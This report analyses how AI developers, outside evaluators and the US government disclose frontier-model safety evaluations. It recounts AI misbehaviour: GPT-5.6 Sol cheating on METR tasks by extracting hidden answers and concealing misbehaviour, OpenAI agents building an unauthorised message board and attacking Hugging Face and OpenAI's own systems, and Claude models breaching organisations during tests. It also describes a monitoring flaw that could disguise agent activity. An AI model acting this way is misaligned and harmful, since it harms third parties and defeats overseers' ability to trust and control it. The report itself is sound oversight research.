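xAI had also committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model report. Larger companies missed launches in 2025 as well. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. These cases show why the definition of a "major" release matters. A company that promises reports only for major releases, and decides for itself which ones qualify, can skip a report without technically breaking its promise.

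Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some alarming results before a general release. Anthropic gave detailed benchmark results for Mythos Preview while the model was still unreleased, and reported a large jump in its cyber abilities. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might reach the Critical level, then confirmed it on 1 September, ahead of the release. These disclosures show that developers do not always hide bad news. However, a high cyber rating also promotes the model as capable, so a company may have commercial reasons to publish it that would not apply to a result such as a failed safeguard.

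Companies sometimes publish an assessment because their tests no longer give a clear answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model remained below its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a version of a longer report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Readers of that report learn much more than that the model is below the threshold, including that Anthropic found this hard to judge.

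### Models used inside the company

A promise to report at launch doesn't cover unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer can still use an unreleased model to write code, generate training data or test other models. A hidden fault in such a model might corrupt safety research or damage the training of its successors before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

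*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for reporting internal uses of AI models. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers usually limit the term to models that only the developer can use. Under the broader definition, developers would still have to explain what a model does in-house after releasing it.

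They want developers to disclose four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how the model differs from public ones, its scores on tests of AI-research skill, and its share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally.
- **Use:** what tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool those monitors.
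- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves worryingly.

The proportion of changes that a human reviews may be the most useful of these figures. Suppose two companies both say they use AI for "coding assistance", but engineers at one check every change to the training code, while engineers at the other check one in twenty. The second company is much more exposed to a mistake or sabotage by the model, and readers couldn't tell that from the general description.

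Such figures could also reveal business plans. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in the computing power a company devotes to internal research that a new model is coming, and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or summarised figures, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. To limit the cost of testing, developers could report scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The researchers admit that these measures can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, but argue that finding dangerous practices early is in a developer's own interest. That is a good reason to look for problems but a weaker reason to publish them, since a company could fix them quietly.

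Outside reviewers can find problems a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies' current promises cover only part of what the researchers propose. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test. When Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks of either kind significantly exceed those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A jump in an internal model's ability in biology alone would not trigger these rules.

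OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to test internal AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, but commits it to publishing results only for "major deployments". The company doesn't specify whether heavy use by its own staff counts as one. Its legal framework covers internal models only in some cases, when the danger is that a model might escape human oversight.

### Breaches during cyber tests

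In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its own breaches. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the company disclosed them on 30 July. The breaches occurred during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. According to Axios, Anthropic said it had discovered the evidence, and its announcement followed OpenAI's. That order suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to check its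 own tests.

The length of the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic withheld anything. If nobody there knew about the breaches until July, most of the delay was a failure to detect them, but if some staff knew in April, it was also a failure to disclose them. These failures need different remedies. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach doesn't help the company discover it sooner. Better monitoring would, and OpenAI says it now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

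Once a company knows about a problem, its own staff largely decide whom to tell. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses whether the law requires it to report an incident and whether to tell anyone outside the company voluntarily. Anthropic's policy requires the company to promptly notify its board of any confirmed violation of the policy that involves a material safety risk, but lets the company choose whether to tell the public.

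## What the published reports leave out

A developer can publish a report for every model and still omit facts that readers need. Sometimes the report omits the verdict, so nobody outside the company learns whether the model has a dangerous ability, or even whether anyone tested for it. In other cases the report states a verdict but omits information needed to check it, such as the score, the questions or the comparison with human experts. Researchers who audited published reports in 2025 found many omissions of both kinds, as well as cases in which readers could not tell what the finding was because a technical detail was missing.

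### Missing results

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models. For each type of risk, the institute noted whether the developer reported any tests, how much detail it gave and whether it included figures. The comparison also included page counts.

| Developer and model | Pages on severe risks | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
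|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 36 | Figures | Figures |
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 | Figures | Figures |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Figures | Figures |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | Tests mentioned, no figures | Tests mentioned, no figures |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No model report | Nothing | Nothing |

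For the last three models, readers could not even tell whether the developer had run any tests.

Another audit covered more companies but used broader questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to energy use. Seven companies reported on themselves for the project. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

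Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' useful abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published measurements of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities because high scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its maker.

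The count of four may include companies that did not test for weapons or cyberattacks, because the index's "risks" include a model's general limitations and trustworthiness as well as severe harms. IBM also had less to protect than most, since it sells mainly to businesses and anyone can download its model. Its example shows that a company can publish a repeatable risk test, but not that it would be safe to do so for a model close to a weapons threshold.

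The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though much of the drop may come from changes to the index. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, and half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

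Companies may publish risk results for only one version of a model, either with or without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reviewed six developers and singled out OpenAI's report on o1 for comparing the two in detail. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on. It reported that the model refused more often than its predecessors, but gave no refusal rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused, and published no results with the safeguards on.

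Developers have a reasonable defence for testing a model only with or only without its safeguards, since either test alone may show that it is safe to release. A model that can't do something dangerous even without safeguards may be safe however often it refuses, and if the safeguards reliably stop dangerous requests, it may not matter what the model could do without them. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people prepare for stolen models, failed safeguards and more capable successors. The defence was particularly weak for Gemini 1.5, because Google let customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

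At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues want every company to state publicly whether its model crossed each threshold, and to give the detailed methods and results to a government institute if security concerns prevent publishing them. The public would then get verdicts from companies that now publish none, but would still have to take each verdict on trust.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, lists the information readers need to check a verdict. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Its 28 items fall into six groups.

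| Group | What the model report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 items) | The ability tested and the attacker imagined; the scores that would show the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for a grading model, which model, its instructions and whether anyone checked its grades |
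| Elicitation (3) | The exact version tested; the safeguards switched on and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing allowed |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Comparison (5) | The people who took the test, their scores and how testers got their best work from them; or, if nobody took it, the reason and another point of comparison |
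| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; the evidence that would have changed it; predictions for coming models; the time staff had to interpret the results; notable disagreements |

Some items are alternatives, such as those for human graders and grading models, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each item has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a stricter one, worth a full point. For example, a developer meets the minimum on model versions by stating which version it tested and whether that was the one it released. For full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier version must also estimate the difference in ability between that version and the released one.

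Several items in the standard guard against developers choosing flattering figures. An average score can hide a dangerous best attempt. In one of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% on its best attempt. The higher score matters because a single correct answer about a weapon could be enough to do harm. Asking developers for results under other conditions also makes it harder for them to try several set-ups and publish only the most reassuring result.

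A developer can withhold hazardous details and still receive credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The developer can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a question about modifying a pathogen. They remove the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but leave enough text to show how difficult the task is.

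STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could meet every item while describing a badly designed test, though a careful reader would have enough information to notice the flaws. The standard also leaves out cyber evaluations, uplift studies and open-ended attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

### Three leading reports against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers, who had all helped write STREAM, chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two researchers graded the report independently before the whole group settled disagreements. They then invited the companies' safety teams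 to object.

Sixteen of the 23 items were met in part or in full by at least one report, and eight were met in full. No report came close to that total on any single test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable items, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory procedures but only 8 of 22 on a set of long biological questions. Anthropic had written more than twice as many pages on severe risks as OpenAI, so length was a poor guide to how well a company documented each test.

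None of the reports met the remaining seven items, which include a sample question, a full description of the elicitation and the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. Security and trade secrets might explain the first two gaps, but Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could publish one redacted question and have an outsider confirm the quality of its elicitation. Security is a much weaker excuse for omitting that evidence, since publishing it would not help an attacker.

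A short passage in the o3 report on the Virology Capabilities Test shows what readers can and cannot check. In this test, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory experiment.

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Multiple choice, one correct answer |
| Score | 59% for o3, the same as for the earlier o1 |
| Human comparison | A human baseline score |
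| Margin of error | No confidence interval |
| Sample question | None |
| Elicitation | No full description |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | None |

In OpenAI's report, o3 did no better than o1 on SecureBio's virology test, so readers might reasonably have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended, harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Both models may have reached the practical ceiling of the easier format, which would explain why it showed no improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have mentioned the discrepancy at the time. OpenAI did clearly explain how it had altered a different test, which covered laboratory procedures.

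Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with human experts. Readers could therefore see steady progress without knowing whether the model had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, leaving out expert scores hid an important finding and a way to check it.

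Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and how to make them. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the test measures recall of facts or the ability to plan a project. With only 33 questions, a score of 20 correct would have a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 75%, so it would be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold in that range.

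### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

Better documentation alone would not justify a company's conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that most reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic failed to support the companies' claims about safety. He said the companies published high scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety, and often failed to draw out their models' full capabilities.

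OpenAI judged that o3 could not yet help novices create known biological threats but was close to being able to. It published results from four biological tests. It described one as nearly too easy to be informative, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain what kept the model below the threshold or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind similarly concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests.

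Anthropic gave a threshold for many of its biological tests, but Stein-Perlman objected that it mostly failed to explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. Anthropic did not give Opus 4's score on one set of simulated networks for cyberattacks, reporting only that it had generally done better than an older model. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's low cyber scores were evidence of safety, although the company had published no threshold for them.

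His evidence on elicitation came partly from differences between testers. On a set of AI-research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's own test, so changing the tester made about ten times as much difference as changing the model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI-research evaluation, based on one attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when it later allowed several attempts. A single-attempt score underestimates what users can achieve if they can try repeatedly and easily recognise the best result.

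Stein-Perlman acknowledged that these examples are selected, so they can't show how often elicitation fails. Anthropic had also stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, though he wanted the company to explain why. His evidence therefore gives stronger support to the conclusion that the companies gave too little information than to his broader claim that their models were substantially more capable than reported. Reed and colleagues independently found that the biological sections of all three reports lacked the same explanations.

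The companies' documents partly answer these criticisms. OpenAI's o3 report describes evaluation results as a lower bound on what a model might do, meaning that better elicitation could raise them. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. Both companies can argue that a safety verdict depends on weighing many kinds of evidence, and that a fixed pass mark would be misleading while the science is young. Reed and colleagues accept this, but argue that a company could publish examples of results that would worry it without promising to follow them mechanically.

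Another possible defence of the companies' high thresholds is that benchmarks consist of short, self-contained tasks, whereas building a weapon takes months of practical work. A model could therefore beat experts on every test and still be of limited use to an attacker. If so, high scores are weak evidence of danger. But then only low scores are reassuring, and the biological scores in these reports were often high. The companies must have based their confidence on other evidence or on judgment, and readers needed an account of both.

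### Reporting in 2026

Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism in its regular Risk Reports and its account of why Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to judge. Both address the missing explanations more than the weak elicitation. Outsiders can assess elicitation only if they know what the testers tried.

Researchers disagree about whether reporting has improved overall. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of independent assessments of AI companies, cites analyses that found a decline in quality, and adds that model reports often give little detail about outside testers' methods. Both could be right if a few leading companies write longer reports while others publish less. The STREAM scores come from three reports on models that have long been superseded, so they don't show what is typical in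 2026.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measures how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. It is based on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It covers practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents, so it doesn't update the earlier counts of missing capability results. But Partnership on AI does report that developers increasingly share information in private, encouraged by recent laws and voluntary commitments. Governments may therefore be learning more about models while the public learns less.

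STREAM grades only the tests that a developer chooses to report. A company could document five harmless results perfectly, leave out a sixth test that alarmed its staff, and lose few or no points. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more recent proposal for reporting AI evaluations, addresses this gap. Reports would state whether testers ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and whether the published figures come from a different version than the released one. They would also include a timeline of when each audience received the results and disclose any legal or strategic limits on publication.

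Under the proposal, testers would also note any use of cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a short code computed from its test plan before running the test. Anyone who later received the plan could use the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. They could therefore detect a threshold that was changed after the result came in, but not a test for which the developer had never published a code.

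Someone outside an AI company needs to be able to ask about the tests it leaves out of its public reports. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell outside evaluators about their internal test runs, including conflicting results, at one of three levels of detail. At the lowest level, the developer makes simple assertions, such as answers to yes-or-no questions. At the next, it describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, it hands over complete internal reports and transcripts. The evaluator would find it hard to detect a false yes-or-no answer, but the developer would have to lie explicitly to give one, which it doesn't have to do to leave a test out of a public report.

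## Outside evaluators and their right to publish

An outside evaluator can ask about tests missing from a model report, but usually only after the developer has agreed to give it access. The developer decides which version of the model the evaluator may use, for how long, and what it may publish. None of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI studied had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

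### What each side gives

The developer gets expert testing and can tell customers and governments that someone independent has examined its model. The evaluator gets to test a model it couldn't otherwise access. Each term of their agreement can affect the findings, even if everyone is honest and nobody edits them.

In their January 2026 paper on outside testing, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and only for days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with so little time may truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability when a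 longer test would have found one.

METR takes no money from the developers it assesses, because payment can sway an evaluator that hopes to be hired again. It does accept free computing credits, and a developer that provides too few can lower its model's score by limiting how many tokens the model can use in the tests.

A non-disclosure agreement restricts the evidence an evaluator can cite. The evaluator may reach a firm conclusion from confidential records but have to publish a vague one because the supporting facts would reveal a trade secret. If the developer also reviews the draft, it can ask for softer wording or delay publication until after the launch. The evaluator may even leave out passages it expects the developer to cut.

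An evaluator will probably want to test the developer's next model too, but a developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else. Developers also choose when to invite anyone. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that companies may commission one-off reviews more readily when they expect good results. Even if every report is accurate, the reports together could then give too favourable a picture.

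### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk.

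METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

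| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers know that METR relied partly on the developer's own figures only because METR disclosed it.

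OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. According to METR, both sides informally understood that these staff would check for confidential information and not change the conclusions. METR also said that it changed no conclusion or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Such an informal understanding is untested until an evaluator finds something that would seriously damage the developer.

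Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed that METR devoted much of a brief summary to reassuring readers about OpenAI. METR argued that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies because it had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had shared the incidents. Transformer contrasted this with a finding by Apollo Research, which also had early access. Apollo found far fewer remarks about being tested in Sol's outputs than in GPT-5.5's. That could mean that Sol is worse at recognising tests, or that it recognises them and doesn't mention it. METR itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection, and that evaluators can't rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

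### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit card

To judge an evaluator's report, readers need to know the conditions under which the evaluator worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluators record these conditions under six headings. It found that most existing reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluator's level of access.

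The table below applies their headings to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which both organisations published.

| Heading | Conditions of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Two METR staff and one from Redwood; no payment from OpenAI |
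| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents, covering 26 June to 13 July |
| Method | AI agents read most of the material; people checked samples |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI; about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries; talks with nine researchers; about $400,000 in free computing |
| Integrity of the process | OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data; the investigators could ask for more |
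| Review | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond a general account of the scope and terms |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI could have redacted much of this but didn't, so a broad right to redact does not always keep embarrassing findings from the public.

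However, the agreed scope excluded a great deal. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations of serious incidents to examine the agents' motives and how training had produced them. The investigators could examine the agents' reasoning, but not the effects of training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate.

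The right to ask for more data proved valuable. The original plan allowed the investigators two days, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. It chose the new set with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. From a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators estimated that they now had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

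The investigators could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents; OpenAI said it had deactivated the model. They also had to take OpenAI's word that no critical step was missing from the record for 26 June to 6 July. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

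OpenAI let the investigators publish thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state on the first page that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI had also made the report harder to withhold by announcing on 29 July that the two groups would publish the terms and scope of their work (OpenAI, 2026).

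OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response. METR says that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure to protect its future access even when no one threatens it, though this account doesn't show that any finding changed.

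### The developers' case for reading drafts

METR thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check drafts for sensitive intellectual property, because this lets them share technical details they might otherwise withhold. A developer may also notice that an evaluator has misunderstood its systems.

Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. In an August post, METR (2026) reported that thieves had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's websites. During the same period, METR had left some sensitive model data reachable through a public tool, though it believes the attackers did not get any. Before publishing this account, METR showed it to several AI companies and made minor changes to the wording.

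Developers' fear of lawsuits extends to outside evaluators' reports because courts can order companies to hand them over, as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to do with a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for outside evaluation therefore takes on risks that a competitor avoids by refusing.

These are good reasons to let a developer correct errors and remove specific secrets, but they do not require giving it a veto over the whole text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the published version left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers can therefore be unsure what is missing even when an evaluator publishes without a developer's approval.

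### From silence to a detailed report

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, can find problems that are almost impossible to see from outside. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, it found that changing one setting could disguise the activity of the company's AI agents and make monitoring much less likely. METR doubted that anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have noticed the flaw.

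Such access also exposes evaluators to far more confidential material, which makes publication harder to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure, and the developer receives the full findings at every level.

| What the public receives | What this buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The least risk of leaks, lawsuits and bad press, so developers may be more willing to take part | No public accountability |
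| A statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates | The public at least knows about the review | Readers may mistake the review itself for proof of safety |
| A summary of the findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how much confidence to place in the findings | They can't examine the evidence, and the two sides may dispute what to include |
| A detailed report, with methods, evidence and open questions | Readers can check the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | More work, more redactions and a greater risk of leaks, so fewer developers may volunteer |

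An exit clause allows the developer to block the findings in either kind of report, as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would have the most reason to use it when the findings were worst.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove narrowly defined categories of sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. The developer would also publish its response to each recommendation. If the developer failed to deal with a serious problem, the evaluator could take the matter to the board or another oversight body.

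### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. He promised the evaluators desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

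Amodei's proposal comes close to a right to publish unwelcome findings. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point, because a company might claim that it covers a finding that the company's monitoring doesn't work, since that news could drive away customers. Much will depend on who settles such disputes. Charnock and colleagues describe Altman's promise only in terms of access, and report no comparable limit on redactions.

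By later in September, the pledges had led to endorsements and proposals. Two embedded assessments, METR's work at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation, took place before the pledges. The AI Evaluator Forum has since backed the idea and set minimum conditions for it. It says evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. The Hugging Face investigation would not have met the condition on editorial control.

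### Legal protection for testers

Testers may also narrow their work or soften their conclusions because they fear a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts include a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations make a similar promise to people who look for flaws in their software.

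Researchers who test a public model without a contract are more exposed, because the developer can suspend their accounts as well as sue them. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers protect good-faith testers from both. The hard part is defining good faith, because a safe harbour has to cover someone who tricks a model into giving dangerous answers in order to report the flaw, but not someone who wants to use the answers.

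Charnock and colleagues also propose that contracts preserve each evaluator's right to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities, by exempting such reports from the confidentiality terms and protecting evaluators from retaliation. This would help most when the agreed route inside the company had failed. It would be harder to protect evaluators from losing future work, because a developer can honour the contract and still choose someone else next time.

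## How the United States government stopped publishing its evaluations

METR worries that developers may stop inviting it if it upsets them. A government testing centre has less to fear from developers, but its political superiors can stop it from publishing at all. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing. The administration has also refused to release the rules under which it now reviews new models.

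### What CAISI does and what it used to publish

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. The Biden administration founded the center, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and role in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after the halt began. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

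CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In the first of these, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing evaluation results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also submit models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May. Officials gave no immediate explanation.

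Although the agreements didn't require it, CAISI published some of its findings. In late 2024, it and the British institute released the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. It later published reports on Chinese models.

NIST had already held back at least one report before Trump returned to office. Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency had never published its account of an October 2024 red-teaming exercise, in which a few dozen researchers at a security conference spent two days deliberately trying to make several AI systems misbehave. They found 139 new ways to do so, such as getting the systems to leak personal data, and exposed weaknesses in NIST's own guidance for testing AI. Unnamed sources told Wired that NIST had shelved this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing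 with the incoming administration. If the sources were right, NIST acted without needing an order, and its reason was unrelated to the risk of helping attackers.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

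The benchmark measures only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must set a threshold on it, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not direct them to inform the public.

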